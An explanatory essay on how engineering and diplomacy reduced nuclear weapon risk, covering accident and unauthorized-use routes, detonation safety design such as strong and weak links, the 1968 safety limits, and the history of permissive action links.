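# Engineering and diplomacy in reducing nuclear risk, and the technical levers available for AI

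## How a nuclear weapon could be used by accident, by mistake or on purpose

Nuclear weapons get their force from splitting atomic nuclei, or from both splitting and fusing them, and a single one can destroy a city. Two have been used in war, both in August 1945. Nine states now have them: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on ballistic missiles on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The world total has fallen since the end of the Cold War because Russia and the United States have dismantled old warheads faster than they deployed new ones, but SIPRI expects that trend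 to reverse.

Histories of nuclear risk usually focus on presidents, treaties and threats, but engineers played a part too. They fitted warheads with safety devices and locks, repaired warning systems that had given false alarms, and found ways to check whether a rival was keeping a treaty. Governments are now looking for technical controls on artificial intelligence, so it matters how much of the fall in nuclear risk came from this work and how far politics decided whether anyone used it. Unlike a bomb, which needs scarce metal, an AI model is a file that people can copy.

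### Warheads and what carries them

When a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron, it splits in two and releases two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. *Nuclear Weapons Technology 101 for Policy Wonks* (Goodwin, 2021), a primer by a former weapon designer, explains why these materials are hard to obtain. Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.72% of natural uranium, so a bomb-maker has to separate it from the rest. Plutonium has long since decayed out of the Earth's crust, so it has to be made in reactors. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction are called fissile material.

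The warhead is the part of a bomb or missile that explodes. In most designs, charges of ordinary high explosive surround a core of fissile material and compress it until it starts a runaway chain reaction. The high explosive can also burn or detonate without causing a nuclear explosion. Goodwin reproduces a photograph of a dismantled American B61 bomb in which the nuclear explosive fills one fairly small grey cylinder, and the hardware laid out around it is for delivering the bomb to its target.

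A weapon's yield is the energy released by its nuclear explosion, expressed as the mass of TNT that would release the same amount. In *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban*, Wiesner and York (1964) put the yield of a one-megaton bomb (a million tons of TNT) at about 50 times that of the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

Three kinds of vehicle carry the long-range weapons. The United States has about 400 land-based missiles in silos, 14 submarines with 20 missiles each, and 94 bombers, some of which carry only conventional arms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Silos are fixed, and an enemy knows where they are. Submarines are hidden, so their missiles are the most likely to survive an attack. Bombers are slow, but unlike missiles, they can be recalled after launch. The military case for having all three came after the weapons were built. The Service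 notes that the United States built three kinds in the early Cold War largely because each branch of the armed forces wanted a share of the arsenal.

Missiles also shortened the time a leader has to decide. A bomber of the 1940s needed some 20 hours to cross between continents. A missile from Russia needs around 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to a separate Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority, and one from a submarine near the coast might need half that. If a president wants to retaliate before the incoming warheads destroy American missiles or the means of commanding them, detection, assessment, the decision and the launch must all fit inside the flight time. Some analysts estimate that this leaves the president less than ten minutes to decide. The deadline is not absolute, because submarines could retaliate later, but it still puts pressure on the president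 to decide quickly.

### Five routes to an explosion

The first route is an accident, such as a bomber crash or a fire in a weapons store, that causes a nuclear explosion nobody intended. This has not happened. In *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, Elliott (2005) counts dozens of accidents with American weapons, none of which caused even a partial nuclear explosion. In two of them, at Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland, the chemical explosive detonated and scattered plutonium. Engineers can reduce the risk by choosing explosives that tolerate fire and isolating the firing circuit from stray current, which is called detonation safety. The risk also depends on how many warheads exist and whether aircraft carry them in peacetime, which engineers do not decide.

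Someone without authority could also set off a weapon, such as a deranged officer, a unit about to be overrun, or the soldiers of an ally hosting it. Engineers guard against this with use control, especially the permissive action link, a coded lock inside the weapon. According to the National Security Archive, American officials wanted such locks to protect against both an ally's seizure of a weapon and a "psychotic attempt" to fire one. The protection depends on the rules for handling the code, and governments decide who holds it and which countries host the weapons.

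In the third case, a leader gives a valid launch order because sensors wrongly indicate that an attack is under way. Locks on the weapons don't help, because the code is sent with the order. Engineers can build better sensors, check one kind against another, and make forces and communications hard enough to destroy that a leader loses little by waiting. Policy determines whether to plan for launch on warning, which means firing before any enemy warhead has landed. Hotlines and advance notice of missile tests are also policy matters, and they require two willing governments. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that the United States proposed launch notifications and crisis communications among the five long-established nuclear powers, and that they had not agreed as of May 2026. In July, China tested a submarine missile, reportedly with little notice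 to the United States.

A leader who understands the situation could also order a nuclear attack deliberately. None of the devices described so far would stop that order. Engineers can help only indirectly, by making missiles that would survive a first strike, so that an enemy gains less by striking first, and by building the satellites and seismometers that let one state check whether another is keeping its promises. Governments decide what to promise, and when to threaten or back down in a crisis. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, and SIPRI records that both sides then took steps to avoid escalation.

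A nuclear weapon could also be used by a new owner, either a state that builds one or a terrorist group that steals one. Secrecy has been a poor barrier to the spread of these weapons. Spies gave Moscow the American designs, Goodwin recounts, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, about four years before intelligence agencies expected it. When China tested a bomb in October 1964, the Federation of American Scientists observed in its newsletter that nuclear secrets do not stay secret, and argued that only enforced international agreements could stop the spread. Fissile material was harder to obtain than designs. According to the same newsletter, the three American plants that separated uranium-235 had used about a tenth of the country's electricity at full production. Engineers can guard fissile material, account for it, and trace it if it turns up in the wrong place, but only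 governments can impose inspections or persuade a state that it is safe without a bomb. They have not managed that with North Korea, which SIPRI estimates has perhaps 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more.

### Always and never

States keep nuclear weapons to deter attack, so an enemy must believe that the weapons will work even in the worst conditions. This rules out an easy way to close the first three routes, which is to take every warhead apart and lock the pieces in different buildings. The political scientist Peter Feaver named the resulting conflict the always/never dilemma. Feaver and Geers (2017), in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, explain that political leaders demand that the weapons always be available, even after a surprise attack, and that nobody ever use them by accident or without authority. Another political scientist,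 Scott Sagan, wrote that the commands in charge of the American arsenal "have been asked to do the impossible" (quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*).

The two demands conflict because every barrier that prevents an accidental detonation can also stick and prevent an intended one. Suppose a warhead has five barriers, each of which opens correctly 99 times in 100, and that their failures are independent. The chance that all five open is 0.99 to the fifth power, or about 95%, so roughly one weapon in twenty would fail to detonate when properly ordered. The W47, a warhead for submarine missiles, had this kind of fault. Its designers had put a wire of cadmium and boron inside the fissile core to absorb neutrons and prevent or damp a chain reaction, and arming the warhead meant pulling the wire out. Elliott writes that the wire turned brittle with age and could snap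 during arming, leaving part of it in the core. The warhead might then fail to explode. Engineers abandoned the scheme and modified the warheads in service.

Measures to ensure that nuclear weapons can "always" be used when ordered make it harder to ensure that they are never used without a legitimate order. From Eisenhower's presidency to Ford's, as many as seven senior American commanders had authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from the president. This removed the incentive to kill the president first. But Feaver and Geers point out that such a commander must hold everything needed to give a legitimate order, and could therefore give an illegitimate one that looked genuine to everyone further down the chain. Arceneaux, who has compared national command systems, argues that delegating this authority early in a crisis makes the crisis more dangerous. Feaver and Geers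 add a third demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons much more tightly than ordinary ones, which can make the other two harder to reconcile.

Some changes make nuclear weapons safer without making the arsenal less effective. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study for the Pentagon, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) give the example of "one-point safe" warheads, which produce no significant nuclear yield if their high explosive goes off at a single point. That change made accidents less likely and, in their judgement, made the arsenal more effective. By contrast, they write, the ability to fire promptly may strengthen deterrence but leaves less time to notice a mistake.

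### "No technical solution"

In October 1964, a year after a treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York asked in *Scientific American* whether the United States would be safer if it resumed the banned tests, and whether any new weapon or defence could make it safe. Wiesner had been President Kennedy's science adviser, and York had been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory and then the Pentagon's head of research.

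Wiesner and York reasoned that even a small warhead is enough to destroy a city, so the outcome depends on whether a missile arrives. If each missile works with probability *r*, then *N* missiles destroy the target with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*, regardless of yield. At 70% reliability, two missiles have a 91% chance of destroying the target and three have a 97% chance. Yield does matter against a hardened silo, but the radius of blast damage grows only as the cube root of yield, so doubling the radius takes eight times the yield. More missiles, or more accurate and reliable ones, were a better investment than bigger bombs, and none of those required a nuclear test.

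Defence looked even worse. In the Battle of Britain the defenders won by shooting down about a tenth of the attacking aircraft, because a bomber that survives only ten trips on average cannot do decisive damage. But if an attacker has ten missiles for each important target, a defence that stops 90% of them fails, because the remaining tenth is enough to hit every target. Wiesner and York estimated that defence had become about 100 times harder. The defender also starts late, since nobody can design a defence before learning something about the weapon it must stop. Their example was Nike-Zeus, a system meant to shoot down warheads one at a time over the largest American cities. Missile designers responded with decoys and multiple warheads, and the Pentagon abandoned Nike-Zeus before deploying it. Wiesner and York were no more hopeful about shelters, because they expected the other side to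 see a large shelter programme as preparation for a first strike.

Both powers had thus grown stronger but less safe. A Soviet attack would have killed millions of Americans in the early 1950s. By 1964 it could kill about 100 million, and the defences the United States had built did little to reduce that number. Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York wrote that year that, in their "considered professional judgment", "this dilemma has no technical solution", and that continuing to look for one in science and technology alone would make matters worse. They thought the way out began with a ban on all nuclear tests, with inspection, and led from there to disarmament. The phrase was also taken up outside arms control, and the ecologist Garrett Hardin quoted it in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968).

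The calculations in the article all concern deliberate attack, but two years earlier Wiesner had recommended hardware to prevent unauthorized use. His memorandum to Kennedy of 29 May 1962, attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962), reviewed whether the United States could fit locks to its nuclear weapons in Europe. The locks might serve four purposes, each harder than the one before: to stop a lone "psychotic", to satisfy the legal requirement of American control, to prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or a battle, and to make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it. Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably be decisive for the first and would deter the third. The fourth would need weapons that wrecked themselves when someone tampered with them.

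Wiesner also addressed the fear that a locked weapon might fail when needed. Wiesner thought the mechanism was simple enough not to make the weapons less reliable, but a weapon could not be fired if its unlocking number never arrived from headquarters. The memorandum therefore proposed that commanders could release the numbers in an emergency to the American custodians in the field, who would then be as ready to fire as they had been before the locks. Wiesner left how many weapons to lock to the president as a question of policy, but urged a vigorous programme to build better electronic locks into all future weapons. Eight days later Kennedy chose the widest of the five options, locks for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, whether in American or allied hands.

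## Detonation safety: keeping a warhead from exploding in an accident

Detonation safety protects against accidents such as fires, crashes, lightning strikes and electrical faults, while use control protects against people who hold a weapon without authority to fire it. Both mostly consist of open switches in the arming circuits, but Sandia National Laboratories, which designs those circuits for American warheads, has kept the two separate. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, explains that the switches need to close at different times. A safety switch should close as late as possible, when the weapon is irrevocably on its way to a target, whereas a use-control switch should close soon after a valid order arrives, so that the crew is ready to fire.

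Detonation safety does not cover the scattering of plutonium either. If a warhead's high explosive goes off in a crash and spreads plutonium, but the nuclear yield stays below the equivalent of four pounds of TNT, detonation safety has worked by the American definition.

### Sealed weapons

In early American bombs, the nuclear material was a separate capsule. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) describes how crews stored the capsule in a container called a birdcage and usually inserted it into the bomb during flight, in the bomb bay. In *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, Sandia engineers Plummer and Greenwood (1998) call this the ultimate in detonation safety, because no weapon existed until someone put the parts together. Accidents made this precaution necessary. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, Weaver counts five accidents in 1950 alone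 and more than 30 further accidents and incidents over the next decade.

But the capsules had to be tracked, handling them exposed workers to more radiation, and inserting one in mid-flight was easy to get wrong. Inserting one into a missile warhead in flight was impossible. Assembly time also mattered more as fear of a surprise attack grew. In the late 1950s, designers began sealing the nuclear material inside the weapon at the factory. Sealed weapons were easier to maintain and always ready, but a crash could now involve a complete bomb.

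Switches now had to provide the protection that distance once had. Many bombs had a "ready/safe" switch that a small motor turned when it received 28 volts from the aircraft. This was supposed to happen only when the crew armed the bomb, but a loose wire could supply the voltage, and so could a crew member who bumped the control or, Weaver adds, played with it when bored. From 1958 Sandia also pressed for environmental sensors, which block the firing signal until they detect the acceleration or air pressure of a real delivery. These suit missile warheads, since a fire in a storage bunker doesn't reproduce the conditions of a launch. The Army objected that another switch would make the warhead less reliable. The sensors were less suited to bombs, because a bomb falling out of a broken aircraft experiences much the same conditions as one dropped on purpose.

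On 24 January 1961, the right wing of a B-52 failed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the aircraft broke up with two bombs aboard. One fell free and broke apart on the ground. The other came down on its parachute with little damage. In a 1969 memorandum, later partly declassified, the Sandia engineer Parker Jones wrote that the second bomb had four safety mechanisms and that the breakup and fall had damaged or activated three. The fourth, a ready/safe switch in the "safe" position, kept the firing signal from the explosives. Jones called it a "dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" and noted that bombs had flown with the switch already enabled because of shorted wires or human error.

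So the safety device that worked at Goldsboro was the last one left, and it was of a type with a record of failing. According to Stevens, Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the bomb respond better to such an accident, and the kits were ready, but the Air Force had not yet installed them. After the crash, the Air Force took bombs of that type off alert until it had installed the kits. In 2001, classification rules still prevented Stevens from describing the results of the examination of the recovered parts.

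In December 1964, a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire. The weapons went suddenly from very cold to very hot, a change their designers had not considered. Engineers were beginning to realize that they could not list every possible accident and design for each one.

### When the high explosive goes off

Switches cannot stop an impact or a fire from detonating the high explosive directly. If that happens, a runaway chain reaction starts only if the explosive compresses the core evenly enough. Since 1968, the American standard for a one-point-safe warhead has required less than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT if the high explosive detonates at any one point. Mello (1995), in *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, adds that the design must meet this standard without any mechanical device. A design that depended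 on something like the neutron-absorbing wire that turned brittle in the W47 would therefore not qualify.

Two accidents tested the principle. On 17 January 1966, a B-52 carrying four bombs collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, Spain, and the high explosive in two of the bombs detonated when they hit the ground. Searchers recovered a third bomb from the sea in April. The United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. On 21 January 1968, another B-52 crashed and burned on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland, and an explosion scattered plutonium from its four bombs. The cleanup took four months and removed about 237,000 cubic feet of ice, snow, water and debris.

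Neither accident produced a nuclear yield. The cores behaved as one-point safety requires, although a handful of explosions is too few to confirm a probability as low as one in a million. However, nothing in the design prevented the plutonium from escaping. The day after Thule, the Air Force ended its airborne alert, under which bombers had flown around the clock with nuclear weapons. That may have done more to prevent another accident like Palomares than any new component, since Mello calculates that aircraft were involved in 84% of serious nuclear weapon accidents.

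### One in a billion and one in a million

How safe a warhead ought to be was a surprisingly muddled question until 1968. An early Pentagon study assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended a ceiling of one chance in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 per year for atomic bombs. Later requirements typically gave the figure of one in a million, but omitted whether this was per weapon, per year or for the whole arsenal. Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic weapons, saw how this could look. If the figure applied to each weapon and there were 10,000 of them, the national risk would be

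10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100.

Stevens writes that nobody in authority could have accepted that. In a letter of 14 March 1968, Walske set limits with units attached, which are essentially still in force. In normal storage and operation, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion per warhead over its lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a crash or fire, it must not exceed one in a million per warhead for each accident or exposure. Both limits apply until the weapon receives the signal that begins arming or, for a missile, until launch. Between a missile's launch and the final arming signal, the limit is one in 10,000. For a stockpile of 10,000 warheads, the first limit allows at most a one in 100,000 chance of a premature detonation over the warheads' lifetimes.

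The one-in-a-million limit applies to the chance of a detonation once an accident has happened, not to the chance per year. Two air forces with identical warheads could both meet it, even if one had ten times as many crashes and therefore ten times the annual risk.

Walske told the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then built the warheads, that he did not expect the new limits to add cost or development time. This was optimistic. Wolfgang estimates that engineers would need tens or hundreds of thousands of copies of a device to show by testing that it fails less than once in a million times. That is far more than the weapons themselves require, and many of the tests would destroy the device. Donnell (2011) argues in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that no number of destructive tests would be enough, given the uncertainty about what accidents might occur. So engineers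 had to build the safety into the design and be able to explain why it would work.

### Strong links and weak links

Sandia set up a detonation safety department in 1968, with Stevens as manager and the engineer Stan Spray leading the design work. They inherited elaborate calculations based on guesses, such as that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuit, or that a short circuit to ground would disable the weapon. Stevens recalls contractors estimating probabilities so small that no amount of data could have supported them.

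Spray's group burned and crushed components to see what would happen. Plastic insulation charred and began to conduct electricity, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could end up touching. One test exposed a fault in the warhead for the Walleye, a guided bomb, when the factory had finished only about five of the warheads. Sandia had those recalled and added fuses. Spray showed the charred hardware to visiting officials in what people called the burned-board briefing, which about 5,000 people had attended by 1990.

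The group decided to design a small region of the warhead whose behaviour they could predict even in an accident nobody had imagined, rather than keep trying to predict everything a wrecked warhead might do. They worked out the idea in 1969 and 1970, and it became known as Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety. It has three principles.

The first is isolation, which places the parts that a nuclear detonation depends on inside a barrier that keeps out electrical and other energy. Engineers call the protected space the exclusion region. A complete barrier would also prevent intentional detonation, so the arming and firing energy needs a way in. Rugged mechanical switches called strong links block this path until they receive a deliberate arming signal, and they stay in the safe position if an accident damages them.

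The arming signal must also be unlike anything an accident could produce, which is the principle of incompatibility. The old 28-volt switches fell far short of this, because wiring throughout the aircraft carried 28 volts. A strong link responds only to a "unique signal", a pattern of two kinds of pulse that is often 24 steps long, and a wrong step locks the switch. The weapon does not store the pattern, which comes from outside when the crew deliberately arms the weapon. Weapons typically have two strong links with different patterns. One requires a human decision, and the other requires evidence that the weapon is on a proper flight path. The coded locks, rather than these patterns, are meant to keep unauthorized people out.

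No barrier survives every fire, so a third principle, inoperability, is needed. A weak link is a component that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails early and permanently in an accident. It is often the capacitor that stores the energy to fire the detonators. The capacitor is made with a material that melts at a fairly low temperature, so it stops working before the fire is hot enough to damage the strong links. Wolfgang compares the weak link to an ice cream bar in the same fire as a steel padlock. Engineers call this the thermal race, and the weak link must fail first in every weapon.

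### Why independence matters

Nobody can show that one switch meets the one-in-a-million limit, but engineers can make a reasonable case for one in a thousand. They put two such switches in series. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in an accident is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Now suppose that there is also a one-in-10,000 chance of some single event that defeats both switches together, such as a manufacturing fault that they share. The probability becomes

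0.0001 + (0.9999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.000101,

or about one in 9,900. The result is roughly a hundred times worse than the requirement, and better switches would hardly help. If each were ten times more reliable, the total would still be slightly above one in 10,000, because almost all of the risk now comes from the shared cause.

Designers therefore use different mechanisms for the two strong links and try to give each its own weak link. Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that this isn't always possible in the space available. In the first generation, the capacitor was not always next to the strong links, so a local hot spot could compromise a strong link before the capacitor failed. The cables to the detonators were another weakness because they had to run outside the protected firing set, where an accident might expose them. Livermore, one of the two laboratories that design the nuclear parts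 of American warheads, responded by adding a strong link at the detonator. It keeps a small explosive pellet out of line with the main charge until the weapon is armed.

Operators can also make a bomb less safe than its design figures by bypassing a safety feature. The B61-5, the first bomb with the new hardware, went on alert in Europe aboard F-4 aircraft that were too old to send the unique signal in flight. The ground crew could have sent it before take-off, but the Air Force chose to use a bypass switch on the bomb's casing when loading it. The aircraft then stood alert with one of the bomb's two safety features disabled, which on the nominal figures reduced its protection to one in a thousand. Stevens objected and took the matter to higher management.

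The modern design would have had a clear advantage at Goldsboro, because one of its two strong links would have stayed locked unless the disintegrating aircraft had somehow produced the right pattern of pulses. The switch used in 1961 needed only a simple voltage. The other strong link, which checks the flight path, might not have helped much, since a fall under a parachute resembles an attack.

### Twenty years to equip half the stockpile

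Sandia had developed the system by 1972, and the first weapons with it entered the stockpile in 1977. In 1990, only half of the weapons had it. Some of the resistance came from the armed services, which worried about reliability and readiness, but some came from inside the laboratories.

In February 1974 Sandia's Bob Peurifoy, who directed weapon development, and his vice president Glenn Fowler proposed refitting the older bombs that aircraft carried on alert. By Stevens's account, two other vice presidents argued that a refit would imply that Sandia's earlier work had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that research was a better use of the money. Fowler still put the safety concerns in writing to the government that November. He recommended a ten-year programme to retire or refit seven types of weapon and replace four more. Until then, he wrote, aircraft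 should carry the weapons on alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

The government responded by commissioning safety studies of each weapon. Its senior officials for nuclear weapons reportedly became furious when they saw the burned-board display. Stevens took part in these events and clearly favors one side, but Weaver similarly describes approvals and funding that took years or even decades. Both the Pentagon and the laboratories were reluctant to pay for expensive changes to weapons that had never gone off by accident. So the new system was mostly introduced in new weapons, as old ones were retired.

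Accidents with old weapons continued. On 19 September 1980 an airman working in a Titan II missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket, which fell about 70 feet, bounced and punctured a fuel tank. Some eight hours later the fuel vapour exploded, killing one person and throwing the missile out through the silo door. It landed about a thousand feet away. The warhead, an older type without strong links, was intact and had leaked no radioactive material. This is weak evidence about the switches, because those in an intact warhead may never have been tested as they were at Goldsboro.

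The argument reached a crisis over the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert. The Energy Department's representative on the official safety study group dissented from its findings and judged the missile unsafe by the existing standards. Pentagon officials wanted numerical estimates of the risk, which Sandia's engineers had long resisted giving on the grounds that nobody could predict how the older hardware would behave in a fire. In spring 1990 the directors of all three weapons laboratories expressed concern to Congress, and *The Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon had decided to keep the missile on alert. In June Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the missiles off the bombers. A joint study finished in July did include numerical estimates, and it agreed that the missiles' safety was inadequate.

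### The Drell panel

By then Congress had asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to examine the safety of the whole stockpile. In December 1990 they reported that, for some warheads, the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than previously believed. They based this finding on more detailed computer analysis than earlier reviewers had used. The public version of their report was vague about which warheads were affected.

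The panel was more specific about the Trident II submarine missile. Its W88 warheads, which contain ordinary high explosive, sit in a ring around the third-stage rocket motor, whose propellant can detonate. An exploding motor could conceivably set off the warheads' explosive at several points at once, which one-point safety does not cover. Donnell reports that two decades later, designers had to evaluate this danger but still had no numerical limit to meet.

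To better protect against scattered plutonium, the panel also recommended two features for every nuclear bomb and cruise missile carried by aircraft. The first, insensitive high explosive, is extremely hard to detonate by accident, so a crash is far more likely to burn it than to explode it. The second, a fire-resistant pit, encloses the plutonium core in a heat-resistant shell. The shell can help in a jet-fuel fire, at around 1,000°C. It does not help reliably in burning rocket propellant, which can reach about 2,000°C, or at all if the explosive detonates.

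Of the two, the explosive matters much more. Drell estimated that scattering plutonium by explosion is about 100 times worse than by fire. If explosions and fires were equally likely, preventing the explosions would remove about 99% of the expected harm. But insensitive explosive is less energetic, so a missile that uses it must give up some yield, range or warheads. The designers of the W88 had left it out for that reason.

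### Was further redesign worth it?

Five years later Greg Mello, writing for the California citizens' group Tri-Valley CAREs, argued that the work of making warheads safe was done. The older weapons without the new electrical safety system were being retired. President George H. W. Bush had taken bombers off alert in September 1991, so their bombs were in bunkers, and the Navy had stopped loading Trident missiles into submarines with the warheads attached. Mello thought operational changes like these were cheaper and more effective than new designs. He quoted the Pentagon's senior nuclear official, who had told Congress that the stockpile was "safe, secure, and reliable", and a Navy admiral who saw no safety gain in changing the W88's explosive. That change alone would have cost more than $3 billion.

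He also argued that redesign could make things worse. The Livermore physicist R. E. Kidder had estimated that it would take about three nuclear tests to prove a fire-resistant pit in each warhead type and six to prove insensitive explosive. The United States had stopped testing, so redesign would force it either to resume, which might encourage other countries to test, or to rely on untested warheads. Manufacturing thousands of new plutonium cores would endanger workers and produce waste. In his view, the laboratories were promoting safety because the end of the Cold War had taken away their main work, designing new weapons.

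According to Mello, the laboratories argued that safety work was unfinished and helped to justify new experimental facilities. Some of their officials had warned that a plutonium accident could be "worse than Chernobyl", a claim Mello considered exaggerated at least a hundredfold. Weaver, a Sandia engineer, made a better case for continued safety work in 2014. He pointed out that engineers in the 1950s and 1960s also believed their weapons were safe, until accidents and tests proved them wrong. The laboratories had also lost experience during the years without new designs, and engineers on the W76-1, a refurbished submarine warhead, had to rediscover why their predecessors had made certain choices. This is a good reason to keep studying and inspecting warheads, but a weaker reason to replace their nuclear parts.

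Drell himself agreed with Mello on that narrower question, as did Peurifoy, who had spent years fighting for the electrical refits. They concluded that the nuclear parts should stay as they were under a test ban. If the Trident needed improving, they wrote, the Navy could shield the third-stage motor or change its propellant, with a loss of about 4% in range. But Mello declared the electrical problem solved too soon. Three years later Plummer and Greenwood wrote that the oldest weapons in the stockpile still had no unique-signal strong links, and that engineers were struggling to find room for them.

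Later programmes have mostly followed the cautious course. By 2012, according to Wolfgang, all modern American weapons followed the three principles. In 2014 the W76-1 was in full production with improved strong and weak links. The B61-12, a refurbished bomb, was also to have new links, but its planners had shelved more ambitious safety changes because of cost and time. Work was also under way on the W88 and on a new fuze for the W87. At a 2012 workshop on warhead safety and security, most participants worried more about cyberattacks and command and control than about detonation safety.

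Much less is public about other countries' warheads. The United States has exchanged some safety information with Britain under their 1958 defence agreement, and Sandia has published the general principles in open papers. In the mid-1990s a Sandia study and a NATO workshop favoured informal exchanges among the five long-established nuclear powers, and Weaver suggested that India and Pakistan might benefit too. One risk the studies identified was that a rival with safer warheads might feel able to keep more of them ready to fire.

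## Use control: locks against unauthorized use, and sharing them with rivals

A warhead that is safe in a plane crash can still be stolen, or fired without authorization by the soldiers who guard it. Use control, as Stevens defines it, assumes "that access to the weapons has been gained", so it applies after fences and guards have failed, or when the guards themselves are the threat. Strong links are little help here, because a trained crew can produce the signal they require, even though an accident can't.

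The older safeguard is a procedure called the two-person rule. Nobody may go near a nuclear weapon or its controls alone, and two qualified people must watch each other throughout. The rule is a reasonable defence against one deranged officer, but it fails if the two conspire, if one falls asleep, or if an allied army overpowers both. A permissive action link adds a lock whose code neither of them has, so whoever holds the code controls the weapon.

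Before there were locks, the last resort for keeping nuclear weapons from an enemy was to destroy them. In the 1960s, American troops in Europe practised attaching explosive charges to the casings and setting them off before an enemy could overrun the site. Stevens watched these drills at every base on one tour and admired the troops' speed. He thought only afterwards about what blowing up a whole store of warheads would do to the surroundings.

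### A sentry with a carbine

By 1960 the United States was stationing nuclear weapons across Europe, including some that allied aircraft and missiles would deliver. The weapons were supposed to stay in American custody until a war. In December 1960 members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the weapons programme for Congress, toured the bases to check whether they did. Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at the Los Alamos laboratory, joined them as scientific adviser. Garwin (2015) recalls in *Harold M. Agnew* that Agnew had photographed the Hiroshima bombing from an accompanying plane and later directed the laboratory.

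The origin story of the locks comes from what they found on one runway. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver, who wrote a 1987 history of the locks, admit that the details are hazy, including whether it happened in Germany or Turkey. An allied aircraft stood ready to take off with American nuclear weapons aboard and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only visible American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. One of the visitors asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to take off. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

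Agnew already knew of a better solution. Earlier that year, two Sandia engineers, Leon Smith and Don Cotter, had briefed him on new safety components, including a switch invented by their colleague Don Wilkes. The switch sat inside the weapon and closed when it received a series of electrical pulses from outside. Sandia wanted it for demolition charges, which soldiers carry into position and leave there. These weapons never accelerate or fall, so an environmental sensor would have no flight to detect, and the pulses would serve as the signal instead. After the trip, Agnew realized that if only certain people knew the pulses, the switch would also control who could use the weapon. This safety device became the first permissive action link.

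In a 2005 interview for the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, Agnew said that he and Cotter wrote to the Joint Committee, whose staff director, James Ramey, pushed the idea hard and arranged hearings where they could demonstrate the device. Agnew said that accounts crediting Ramey with the invention were wrong. The committee's report on the bases went to the new president, John F. Kennedy, who halted the dispersal of nuclear weapons among the NATO allies while officials worked out what to do.

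### Kennedy's order and its gaps

Three high-level committees secretly studied whether to use locks during 1961 and early 1962. Not all members wanted them, and some studies concluded that ordinary security measures were enough. Kennedy settled the question on 6 June 1962 with National Security Action Memorandum 160, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He chose the broadest of Wiesner's five options.

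Money was not much of an obstacle. The narrowest option would have covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft on alert. It would have cost $2.9 million, and engineers could have finished it by June 1963. Kennedy chose an option that also covered American weapons, including those based in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters. It would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. The project received the highest national priority in March 1963, according to The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*.

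Even the widest option left gaps in protection. Some bombs could not easily take the new electromechanical switch, so they would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. Crews would keep the plugs for those bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no specific hardware to offer for the Davy Crockett, a tiny nuclear weapon for front-line troops that was among the easiest to carry off, because it was so small and might be so far forward.

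### Why commanders objected, and why one general didn't

Agnew remembered two objections from the armed forces: that the locks showed a lack of trust, which was true, and that the code might not arrive. He thought the second missed the point, because nobody was supposed to fire without an order anyway, but it was more serious than he allowed. A spoken order can reach a unit by several routes and be understood even if it is garbled, but a code has to arrive complete, possibly from a headquarters that the enemy has just bombed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness."

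The armed forces won at least one concession, over the device's name. Sandia had called it a "prescribed action link", but during the committee studies the services insisted on "permissive" instead. After the first locks arrived, some officers still resented them, believing that civilians had forced the equipment on them and that it was unreliable enough to endanger their missions. There was some evidence of unreliability, since the batteries and chargers for the code equipment did begin to give trouble. Sandia sent two engineers, Ken Flynn and Gene Ives, to Europe to help the crews and report what needed redesigning.

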